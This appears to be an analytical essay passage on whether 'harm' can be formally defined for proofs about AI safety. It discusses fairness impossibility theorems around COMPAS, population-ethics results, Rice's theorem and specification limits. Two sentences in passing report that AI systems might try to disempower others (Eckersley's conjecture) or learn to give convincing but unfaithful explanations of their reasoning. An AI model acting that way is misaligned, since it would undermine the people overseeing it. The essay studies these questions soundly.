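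SNOMED CT's logic comes from a tradition that Brachman helped found, and it doesn't let anyone cancel part of a definition. It can also express much less than Cyc's language, which is partly why the software is fast.

Other reasons this works for medicine are that a central organisation can stipulate what a term means, and that doctors have good reason to accept its definitions, since they want to exchange records. If the organisation changes a definition, nobody thinks it has made a mistake about what appendicitis is, in the way that a philosopher might be mistaken about what harm is.

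The definitions also leave the hardest part, deciding whether a concept applies, to people. SNOMED CT defines appendicitis in terms of "appendix" and "inflammation", but a doctor has to examine the patient to decide whether the appendix is inflamed. For many other concepts, the editors give only some necessary conditions. A similar vocabulary could define "poisoning instructions" as instructions whose purpose is to poison someone, which would help people file incident reports. But a verifier that had only the text would still need a formal test for whether its purpose was to poison someone.

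### If rules cost almost nothing

Cyc's staff took four decades to write about 30 million assertions. Axiom's AI agents wrote more lines of Lean than that in less than a month. A line of Lean isn't equivalent to a common-sense assertion, but the labour of writing rules is clearly no longer the main obstacle, and a modern Cyc could be far larger than Lenat's for a fraction of the cost.

Lenat and Marcus suggested something like this in 2023. A language model would propose new assertions, and Cyc would check whether it could already prove or disprove them. Their trial with GPT-3 went badly. For example, when GPT-3 translated a question about touching a blue object, it represented the toucher as a date. Current models are much better.

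The proposed check is useful, but it compares new rules only with old ones. An early version of Cyc inferred that a melted bronze statue was still a statue. The staff had entered a rule that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that statues need to keep their shape. The rules were consistent with each other, and the staff found the error because they knew what a statue is and could see that the conclusion was absurd.

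Axiom's agents had a proof checker to reject every faulty step, but no such checker exists for common-sense rules like "animals have heads". Jellyfish don't have heads, but this doesn't refute the rule because it is only a default. We can add an exception for jellyfish or replace the rule with a narrower one, but we can't use logic to decide which is better. With rules about harm, the people making that choice may also disagree about whether a rule's conclusion is absurd.

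## What do the impossibility results about fairness imply for harm?

Researchers have found it easier to write formal definitions of fairness than of harm, at least for algorithms that make predictions about people. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven proposed criteria for a fair algorithm, each of which a computer can check by comparing the algorithm's predictions with what later happened. But mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that some of these criteria conflict in almost every realistic case, so plausible conditions on harm might conflict too.

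### The COMPAS dispute

The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The program scores each defendant from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire about topics such as prior arrests, employment, housing and drug use, but not race.

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years. Its article *Machine Bias* reported that COMPAS made mistakes about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but in very different ways. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

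Northpointe replied that COMPAS was equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's own figures imply that about 63% of the black defendants whom COMPAS flagged as medium or high risk reoffended, as did about 59% of the white ones. ProPublica answered that equal accuracy might satisfy the judges who use the scores, but that defendants whom the program wrongly classifies as future criminals would see it very differently.

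*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in the dataset that had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the figures of 63% and 59%, but it barely changes the error rates that ProPublica complained about. A more basic problem is that everyone in the dispute used arrests as a stand-in for crimes. If the police arrest members of one group more readily, the groups will appear to reoffend at different rates even if they behave the same way.

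### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe's kind of fairness made ProPublica's kind impossible. Her result uses four quantities, which we can calculate separately for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of people who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
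- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.

As a share of the whole group, the people whom the program flags correctly make up p × (1 − FNR), and those whom it flags wrongly make up (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people for every correctly flagged one. Therefore:

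> (1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's equation:

> FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. (The exception is a program that never flags anyone wrongly, since its FPR is zero in both groups.) Suppose that PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.3, and that each group has 400 people:

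| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Correctly flagged | 140 | 56 |
| Wrongly flagged | 35 | 14 |
| People who don't reoffend | 200 | 320 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | about 4.4% |

We could make the error rates equal by giving up equal PPV. If the program flagged 17.5% of the people in group B who don't reoffend, as it does in group A, it would flag 56 people in group B wrongly and 56 correctly. A flag would then mean an 80% chance of reoffending in group A but only a 50% chance in group B, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged people from the two groups differently.

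In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. If COMPAS had a positive predictive value of 61% and a false negative rate of 38% for both groups, roughly the averages of its actual figures, its false positive rates would still be about 41% and 25%. That gap is 16 percentage points, compared with the 22 that ProPublica found.

### The theorem about risk scores

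Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.7, 70% reoffend.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
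- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

According to the theorem, a program can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

We can see why with a little algebra. Let x be the average score of people in a group who reoffend, and y the average score of those who don't. If the group's base rate is p, its average score is px + (1 − p)y. Calibration requires this to equal p, so p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same for both groups. Unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0), only one value of p solves the equation, so the groups must have the same base rate.

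The theorem covers every way of assigning scores, including human judgement. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. A program could then meet them by giving everyone the same score, but that score would be useless to a judge.

### Does fairness require all of these conditions?

Hedden argues that the impossibility results don't rule out a fair algorithm. Suppose each person gets a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm ignores which room people are in, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair.

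Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in line with their labels, half the people in each room get heads. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. The algorithm meets only one of the eleven criteria, calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is a requirement of fairness, though violating one may be evidence of unfairness.

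A single counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't always necessary. But Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike room membership, affects people's lives and the information a program has about them. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò and others. They argue that most real systems make morally different kinds of predictions from the one in Hedden's example, and that different kinds call for different criteria.

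Even calibration can conflict with the plausible condition that an algorithm should ignore group membership. In another of Hedden's examples, the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. An algorithm must use the room to give calibrated scores. Hedden would give up the requirement to ignore group membership, but many people would find this hard to accept if the groups were races.

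Another response is to meet the criteria only approximately. davidhoze writes in *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem* that Andrew Bell and colleagues tested this on five real datasets in 2023 and found many models that met several supposedly incompatible criteria if they allowed differences of 2–10% between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that even approximate fairness requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, but "nearly" can allow sizable differences. If group B had a base rate of 0.4 instead of 0.2, a program with the same error rates for both groups would have a PPV of 80% in group A and 73% in group B. Some people might accept that 7-point difference, but probably not the 30-point difference in the original example.

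The right criterion may also depend on what the prediction is for. Chouldechova says that flagging equal shares of each group suits hiring or university admissions, where the law may require it, but is hard to justify when predicting crime. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose as a general principle that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, whatever their race or similar traits. If detaining people is justified because they would in fact reoffend, the principle supports equal error rates. If it is justified because they have a high risk of reoffending, people with the same risk should have the same prospects, and the error rates can differ. The disagreement is then about what justifies detention, which no theorem about error rates can settle.

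### Do the theorems apply to harm?

The fairness theorems apply to a program that detects harmful text, but not directly to a definition of harm. They are about how often predictions are wrong in different groups, and a predicate such as Harmful(y) isn't a prediction. For example, if 50% of the posts that users report in one language are harmful, but only 20% in another, a detector that makes mistakes can't in general have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate for both languages. To measure these rates, we would need to know which posts are harmful.

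Fairness can also become part of a definition of harm when we add up harm to many people. Beckers and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. The expected harm is the same, but many people find it worse to single out a victim. If a definition of total harm included conditions about equal treatment, some of those conditions might conflict with each other.

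More generally, plausible conditions on a definition can contradict each other, in which case no definition satisfies them all. This could also undermine a proof. Suppose a theorem takes several conditions on Harmful as axioms instead of defining it. If the axioms contradict each other, we can prove anything from them, including that every model is safe. To show that the axioms are consistent, we need only find one predicate that satisfies them all, even if it's a poor definition of harm.

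### Impossibility theorems in population ethics

Population ethics is a closer parallel than algorithmic fairness, because it is about how good or bad outcomes are for people. It asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses several theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The simplest has four conditions, which all apply when other things are equal:

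- Quality: at least one population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population, of any size, in which everyone's life is barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: for any group of well-off people, there is some larger number of badly off people such that it would be at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, even at a level only slightly above that of the badly off.
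- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, one has perfect equality, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.

To see the conflict, suppose that the population in the quality condition has a million people with a welfare of 100, and that lives with a welfare of 1, 2 or 3 are barely worth living. We first raise the million people to 101 and add a very large number of people at 1, which is no worse by dominance addition. We then give everyone a welfare of 2, which is at least as good by inequality aversion if we added enough people. Finally, we raise everyone to 3, which is better by egalitarian dominance. The huge population at 3 is therefore better than the million people at 100. But the quality condition implies that the million people are at least as good.

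Every complete and consistent ranking violates at least one of these conditions. Ranking populations by total welfare violates quality, because enough lives at 3 outweigh any number at 100. Ranking them by average welfare violates dominance addition, because adding people at 1 lowers the average.

Eckersley argues that this is a practical problem for AI systems that make important decisions about people's lives, such as autonomous weapons or software that allocates medical care. Learning values from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because a neural network that gives every outcome a score ranks all outcomes, and the theorem applies to any such ranking.

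Some philosophers respond by accepting one of the unwelcome conclusions, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into an AI system while people disagree so much. He proposes making the system's objective uncertain instead. One version leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. It has to leave at least two comparisons in the cycle open, because if it left only one open, the others would determine it.

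Another version gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n conditions in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating the conditions must add up to at least 1. At least one must then be 1/n or more, which is 25% or more for the four conditions above.

Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful AI systems whose objectives are open-ended and certain would almost always try to disempower others, while those with uncertain objectives would try to disempower only agents that threatened a wide range of objectives.

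A definition of harm could use the same idea and return "yes", "no" or "undecided". A cautious developer could then require a model to avoid undecided outputs as well as harmful ones. But sometimes every available option might be undecided. Eckersley suggests that a system could then do nothing, ask a human or choose at random, and admits that none is ideal.

How much this conflict matters for harm depends on the application. The quality and dominance addition conditions apply to comparisons between populations of different sizes, so it doesn't arise when a chatbot advises one person about a medicine. It could arise for a system that influences how many people are born. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other goals, such as freedom and well-being, but doesn't prove that they exist.

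### Is there an impossibility theorem about harm?

There doesn't seem to be a published theorem showing that some set of plausible conditions on harm itself can't all be satisfied at once. Several results come close, but each is about a particular account of harm or a different question.

In Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example, a series of seemingly acceptable switches leads to a treatment that harms most patients. This conflict arises only if we count patients and ignore how much better or worse off they are. If we score the six outcomes from 1 to 6, all three options have the same average, 3.5.

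Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil raised a related objection in 2025, using Russian roulette. In their example, you must fire either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun at yourself. Each holds one bullet, and whether one gun would kill you is independent of whether the other would. The seven-chamber gun is safer, but switching to it from the six-chamber gun has a 6/42 chance of saving your life and a 5/42 chance of killing you when you would have lived. Someone who gives harm twice as much weight as benefit would therefore keep the six-chamber gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil concluded that such preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for coherent preferences under uncertainty.

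In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply with the same numbers in a different setting. A judge can release a defendant or impose cash bail, which may lead to detention. With bail, 86% of defendants avoid rearrest, compared with 83% if released. But if each defendant's outcome under bail is independent of their outcome under release, bail prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%. Here it seems more reasonable to give extra weight to the harm the state causes.

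Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the axioms if they are preferences over complete descriptions of what happened and what would have happened under each alternative. The preferences can violate the axioms only if we describe options by their actual outcomes alone. This fits with the theorem by Richens and colleagues that objectives based only on actual outcomes can lead to needless harm. Caring about harm in this sense conflicts with ignoring what would have happened, and we can avoid the conflict by no longer ignoring it.

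In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Peet and Pitcovski (2022) describe a three-way choice for the counterfactual comparative account. According to some interpretations of quantum mechanics, almost any event has a tiny chance of a bizarre outcome. If someone dies at 20, then in some possible world as close to ours as any other, they survive but a quantum fluctuation in their brain leaves them in agony for life. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, it is then indeterminate whether their death harmed them.

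Peet and Pitcovski argue that ignoring such unlikely worlds causes trouble when something unlikely actually happens. In their example, a passer-by saves Buster, whose life is miserable, from a fatal fall. A freak quantum event then leads Jeff Bezos to give him ten billion dollars, and he has a wonderful life. The rescue benefited him, but the revised account implies that he would also have benefited from dying, since he stays miserable in most of the worlds where he survives. Peet and Pitcovski conclude that we must reject the account, accept extreme indeterminacy, or give up some appealing principles about harm and benefit.

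This is a problem for one account of harm, but most formal definitions build on that account. Richens and colleagues' formula avoids the extreme indeterminacy because it weights each outcome by its probability, so a very unlikely event hardly affects the total.

*On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements* (Mariotti and Veneziani, 2013) examines the principle that society should not penalise people for changes in their situation that affect nobody else. This economics paper relates the principle to John Stuart Mill's view that society should interfere with people only to prevent harm to others. It proves that any ranking of social outcomes that follows the principle in full and respects unanimous preferences must be dictatorial, meaning that one person's preferences always prevail. Restricted versions of the principle don't have this consequence. The theorem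 is about how society should respond to changes in people's welfare, and it assumes we can already tell whether someone is worse off.

Some philosophers think a definition of harm can meet all the usual conditions. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh takes a list of conditions from Bradley, including that an account should classify cases correctly. Unruh proposes that harm is either a loss of well-being or the presence of ill-being, and argues that this covers every case and still gives a unified explanation of harm. If Unruh is right, Bradley's conditions are compatible, because one account meets them all. But "well-being" and "ill-being" also lack accepted formal definitions, so nobody can yet turn this argument into a proof.

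## Is a complete definition of harm impossible?

The impossibility theorems about fairness and populations rule out only definitions that meet every condition on a list. Eckersley, however, wrote that the population theorems "appear to show" that nobody can formally specify a good outcome. Some researchers go further than the theorems and claim that no complete definition of harm can exist, whatever conditions we set.

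### Young's theorem

*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) argues for this claim using information theory, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Young uses a variable O for the truth about harm, which comes from outside the AI system, and a variable I for the system's specification of harm. For the mathematics to make sense, we can take O to be the right answer about a randomly chosen text and I to be the specification's answer about the same text.

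The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about O to begin with. If half of all texts are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of this uncertainty disappears once we know the specification's answer. It can never exceed H(O), and Young's theorem is that it is always smaller:

> I(O; I) < H(O).

For example, suppose a specification misclassifies a tenth of the harmful texts and a tenth of the harmless ones. The mutual information is then about 0.53 bits, so the specification captures a little over half of the information in O. If the specification made no mistakes, the mutual information would be 1 bit, the same as H(O), so the theorem implies that no specification of harm is ever completely right.

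Young's proof begins with the premise that an external O must contain some information that the specification lacks. But H(O) minus I(O; I) is, by definition, that information, so the premise restates the conclusion and needs its own argument.

The theorem also fails for some external concepts. Suppose an arbiter independent of a chess program decides which positions are checkmate. The written rules of chess determine whether any position is checkmate, so a program that follows them will always agree with the arbiter, and I(O; I) will equal H(O). The theorem also fails if O never varies. If every text in a collection is harmless, there is no uncertainty to remove, so I(O; I) and H(O) are both zero.

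Young acknowledges that critics could challenge the assumption that harm is external, but the chess example is a problem even if we accept it. Harm may well differ from checkmate, since people invented checkmate by writing rules but talked about harm long before anyone tried to define it. A proof would have to use this difference as a premise and show why it matters.

### Does a short definition exist?

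If the text alone determines whether it is harmful, then some predicate correctly classifies every text up to a given length. But that predicate may be just a list of answers, and nobody could write out a list of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ answers. A more useful question is whether harm has a definition short enough to write down.

Most ways of sorting 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts into harmful and harmless can't be defined in a million bits. There are 2 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such sortings, and definitions of that length can pick out at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. Nearly all of the others are random, but people's judgements about harm have patterns. People also make these judgements with finite brains, which suggests that a finite description exists, even if it is as unreadable as the weights of a neural network.

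### The later version

*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) restates the theorem with the added condition that H(O) > 0, which excludes the case where O never varies. Young says the condition means that the concept is ambiguous or depends on context, but entropy doesn't measure ambiguity in this sense. If half the positions in a chess book are checkmate, H(O) is 1 bit, even though none of the positions is ambiguous.

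Young now derives the theorem from externality and the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a signal can't add information about its source. A photocopy, for instance, can't show details that were missing from the original. But a perfect copy loses nothing, so the inequality shows only that I(O; I) is at most H(O). To show that it is strictly smaller, Young still relies on externality, and checkmate is still a counterexample.

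Young also suggests measuring the quality of alignment by dividing I(O; I) by H(O). But a specification that labeled every harmful text harmless and every harmless text harmful would receive a perfect score of 1, because reversing its labels would give the correct ones.

The theorem is now part of a larger research programme, in which Young also considers a set of instructions where each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and asks whether any combination of meanings satisfies a list of constraints. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed combination is easy to check, but no known method always finds a satisfying one quickly. With 30 ambiguous terms, there are about a billion combinations. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) concludes that a system that responds quickly to complex rules can't be checking them completely. That is true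 of the hardest cases, but many others are easy. Posing the problem also requires a list of each term's possible meanings, and making that list is much of the work of defining the term.

The rest of the programme is about physical limits on what a machine can do, such as how fast it can move, which would hold even if its software failed. Young's case for these limits requires only the more cautious claim that complete specification "may be impossible".

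### What disagreement rules out

We can prove something close to Young's theorem if people disagree about the same text. Suppose seven of ten people call a text harmful and three don't. A predicate has to label the text either harmful or not harmful, so its label will be wrong according to at least three of them, however much data we collect.

Here O is a randomly chosen person's opinion, and reading the text doesn't tell us which person we have chosen. About 0.88 bits of uncertainty about O remain for this text. A predicate that depends only on the text can't remove it, so the data processing inequality now implies that I(O; I) is strictly less than H(O). Young proposes estimating the entropy of harm from how much people disagree about cases such as medical triage, which fits this version of the theorem better than the original, where O is a fixed answer.

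Disagreement about what is harmful doesn't rule out every definition of harm. One predicate matches the majority's answer on every text, and for each person there is a predicate that matches that person's answers. No single predicate matches everyone's answers, but the same is true of "tall".

People could also try to agree on what counts as harm before anyone writes a definition. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi proves a lower bound on how much a group of people and AI systems must communicate to reach approximate agreement on a set of objectives. With enough participants or objectives, the group must communicate a lot, however rational its members are. This may be a good reason to limit a definition to a few kinds of harm, but it doesn't show that agreement is impossible.

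### Rice's theorem

Other impossibility results come from computability theory, which studies what computer programs can work out. In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have that property or none does.

For example, no checker can always tell whether a program will ever print "hello". (It is easy to check whether the code contains the word "if", but that is a property of the code rather than of what the program does.)

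The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always do this. We could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever and running forever if the prediction is that it will stop. The checker is wrong about this program, so no perfect checker exists.

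Any program that prints nothing can be changed to print "hello" just before it stops. The new program prints "hello" only if the original stops. A perfect checker for "hello" would therefore solve the halting problem, which we know is impossible.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply Rice's theorem to filters for language models. Since these models can write code, a company might want to block any program that would behave like malware. The theorem implies that no filter can do this correctly for every program. They point out that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, though predicting what programs will do is hard on those too.

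Glukhov and colleagues start with a set of permissible behaviours chosen by the company and show that no filter can always determine whether a program's behaviour belongs to it. This result doesn't show that malware is hard to define. Similar papers also take the definition as given. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) is about detecting "certain pre-defined 'harmful' behavior". *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) assumes a fixed specification and a test that can determine whether a program has violated it within a given number of steps.

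*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines an "alignment property" as any set of computable functions, and applies Rice's theorem to any such set that includes some functions and leaves out others. "Doubles every number" is an alignment property in this sense, so the theorem applies to it just as it does to safety, even though doubling is easy to define.

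Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can build an AI system that is both fully general and provably safe over time. Rice's theorem alone doesn't imply this, because it only rules out checkers that work for every program, and we can still prove things about a particular one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed, finite system can be verified, though perhaps very slowly, and worries more about systems that modify themselves. No algorithm can always determine whether a system will still be safe after its next modification. But a developer could reject every modification that comes without a proof of safety, which would mean rejecting some safe ones too.

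### Why no rulebook certifies every safe program

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who reads the code and decides whether each program may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden operation, called "opening the safe". The gatekeeper accepts only certificates, meaning evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

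For any unsafe program, the number of steps it takes to open the safe is a certificate of unsafety that anyone can check by running the program for that many steps. But Pérez-Acle proves that no finite rulebook can certify all safe programs as safe without also certifying some unsafe ones.

Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture, so a certificate for the program would amount to a proof of the conjecture. Pérez-Acle also shows that any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program will fail to certify a safe one about as long as the rulebook.

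Some rules are even harder to check, such as the rule that a program must eventually answer every request. There may be no certificate that the program follows this rule or that it breaks it, because it might fail to answer a later request, and it might still answer one it hasn't answered yet.

All of these rules are easy to define. A program p is safe if there is no number t such that p opens the safe within t steps. Pérez-Acle notes that each rule has "a short exact description in ordinary arithmetic" and lacks only a procedure for checking it. We have no such description of harm. Pérez-Acle acknowledges this, calling the forbidden operation "a specified event, not a model of harm".

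Even if someone defined harm, checking whether a program is harmful could still be a problem. A good definition would presumably count a program as harmful if running it would destroy people's files. Some harmless programs would then have no certificate, even though the definition was clear.

This may not matter much for ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, running each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while running each for 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the problem mostly comes from programs written to defeat the checker.

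A gatekeeper can also avoid the problem by changing the task. It can check only whether a program breaks the rule within a time limit by running it for that long, though no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. Or it can approve only programs that are easy to check, such as those with no instruction for opening the safe. eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, works similarly. It runs only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

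Chatbot answers have a maximum length, so if a computer could evaluate Harmful(y) for any text y, it could in principle check every possible answer. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, though there would be far too many answers to check in practice.

### Would a definition go out of date?

Some critics question whether a definition of harm or safety would stay correct as the world changed. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that as AI systems become more capable, they encounter new situations and need more complex safety specifications, so any fixed specification eventually becomes inadequate. The acceptable error rate also falls, because societies require accidents to be less likely when their consequences would be worse. Yao presents this as a tension between capability and safety and does not claim "philosophical impossibility".

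Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, bases a similar argument on three philosophical problems:

- Facts about what people choose don't tell us what they ought to choose.
- Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, so no single ranking can represent them fully.
- A widely used AI system changes the world, and its designers can't foresee which distinctions will matter afterwards.

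Each problem has partial solutions, but Spizzirri argues that the problems undermine each other's solutions. For example, collecting more data about people's choices helps less if the values behind those choices conflict. A specification falls into this trap when it stops changing in response to the people and situations it governs.

In one of Spizzirri's examples, developers train a system to be transparent, which they take to mean explaining its reasoning clearly. The system later learns to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. Spizzirri says that the distinction between clear and faithful explanations didn't exist when the developers wrote their specification. But people have always been able to give convincing reasons that weren't their real ones, so a more careful specification could have covered this. Other changes are harder to anticipate,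 and someone defining harm in 1950 would probably not have thought of emotional dependence on chatbots.

Even if every definition eventually goes out of date, one could still be correct today. Some might also adapt without anyone rewriting them. If harm is defined as whatever a group of wise humans would judge harmful, the definition can stay the same while their judgements change, although no computer can apply it.

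Spizzirri also cites a 2026 theorem by Szasz that no finite description of prohibited behaviour can match people's intentions for tasks that "outrun finite description". At least in this form, the result has the same weakness as Young's. The conclusion follows immediately from the assumption that a task outruns finite description, and someone would still have to show that avoiding harm is such a task.

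Spizzirri doesn't claim that values can't be formally represented, and accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor. Spizzirri predicts that no fixed specification will keep autonomous systems reliably aligned, but calls this "an empirical wager, not a logical certainty". A single system that stayed aligned under a fixed specification as it became more capable and autonomous would refute the prediction.

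As an alternative, Spizzirri proposes an "open specification" that changes continuously as the system interacts with people, but concedes that one could reasonably object that this is only a placeholder for a solution. A changing specification would also make proofs harder to use, because a theorem needs a fixed predicate. A proof about one version of the specification would give no assurance about the next.

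## Can a finite set of labelled examples serve as the definition?

One way to define "harmful" is to have people label each text in a collection as harmful or harmless, and then stipulate that "harmful" means "on the list of texts they labelled harmful". This is an extensional definition. It classifies every text, because a computer can check whether any given text is on the list. The list also stays fixed throughout a proof, and nobody has to work out what harmful texts have in common.

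If L is the list and M is the model, a theorem could state:

> for every prompt x in a test set and every text y in L, the probability that M answers x with y is at most ε.

A computer can check each case by multiplying the probabilities that M assigns to the tokens of y and comparing the product with ε. For 1,000 prompts and 10,000 texts, that is only 10 million products.

But M could satisfy this theorem and still be dangerous. Suppose M readily explains how to make a poison, and L contains a 200-token text with the same instructions. Even if M gives each token of that text a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole text is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. M will almost always give the instructions in slightly different words, and those versions aren't in L.

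We could treat unlisted texts as undecided instead of harmless. This would be more accurate, but the theorem would then cover almost none of the answers that M is likely to give.

### How many definitions fit the same list?

People who label examples usually hope the examples will show what counts as harmful in general. Suppose there are N possible inputs and people have labelled n of them. Each of the other N − n inputs could be harmful or harmless, so 2^(N−n) complete labellings agree with the existing labels. If people have labelled four of ten texts, there are 2⁶ = 64 such labellings.

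A fifth label would reduce the number of possible labellings to 32. But for any text still unlabelled, exactly half of the remaining labellings make it harmful, so the list alone gives no reason to expect one answer over the other. This is true however long the list gets, and even a trillion labels would leave almost every possible text unlabelled.

People do learn from examples, so they must favour some labellings over others. In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to justify such a preference. He called an object "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Examining more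 emeralds before then doesn't help, because each will fit both statements.

We can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a date. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". Goodman argued that we rely on "green" because people have used it in many past predictions. This may describe our habits well, but a formal definition can't rely on a habit without stating it.

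The same problem can arise with safety labels. If all the labelled texts are in English, "contains instructions for making a weapon" and "contains instructions in English for making a weapon" fit the labels equally well. A single example in Welsh would help us choose between them more than another million in English. The variety of the examples can therefore matter more than their number, but someone has to think of the relevant differences before collecting examples that cover them.

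### Drawing a region around each example

Engineers who verify neural networks often assume that inputs very close to an example deserve the same label. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, call this approach "data as specification". If people have labelled an image x as a stop sign, the specification for a network f is:

> for every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε, f(x′) = "stop sign".

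The region covers far more than the original image. If ε is 2 and the image consists of 1.8 million whole numbers, each number can take up to five values, so the region can contain as many as 5¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ images. The bridge premise is that all of these images show a stop sign if x does, which is plausible because people would hardly notice the differences.

Proofs about these regions are useful because neural networks often misclassify images in them. An attacker can look for an "adversarial example", an image that looks the same as the original to a person but that the network classifies differently. A proof shows that the region contains no adversarial examples.

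But the region leaves out almost every other photograph of a stop sign. If the photographer takes one step to the left, many pixels along the edge of the sign change from red to the colour of the background, a difference of much more than 2.

Geng and colleagues illustrate the problem with ACAS Xu, the aircraft network. For one kind of head-on encounter, they mapped the inputs that belong to the advisory "weak left", which form an irregular shape. Regions around three examples covered only 4.23% of it. More examples would help here because the map has only two dimensions. But if covering a line takes 10 regions, covering a square takes about 100 and a cube about 1,000. The number grows about tenfold with each added dimension, and an image has 1.8 million dimensions.

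Their alternative uses the network's own neurons, each of which outputs either zero or a positive number. They record which neurons are zero for every example of a class and which are positive for every example. The specification then covers every input that produces this pattern. A pattern from the same three examples covered 10.61% of the "weak left" inputs. A pattern from the whole class covered 26.36%, and leaving out neurons that the proof didn't need raised this to 32.43%.

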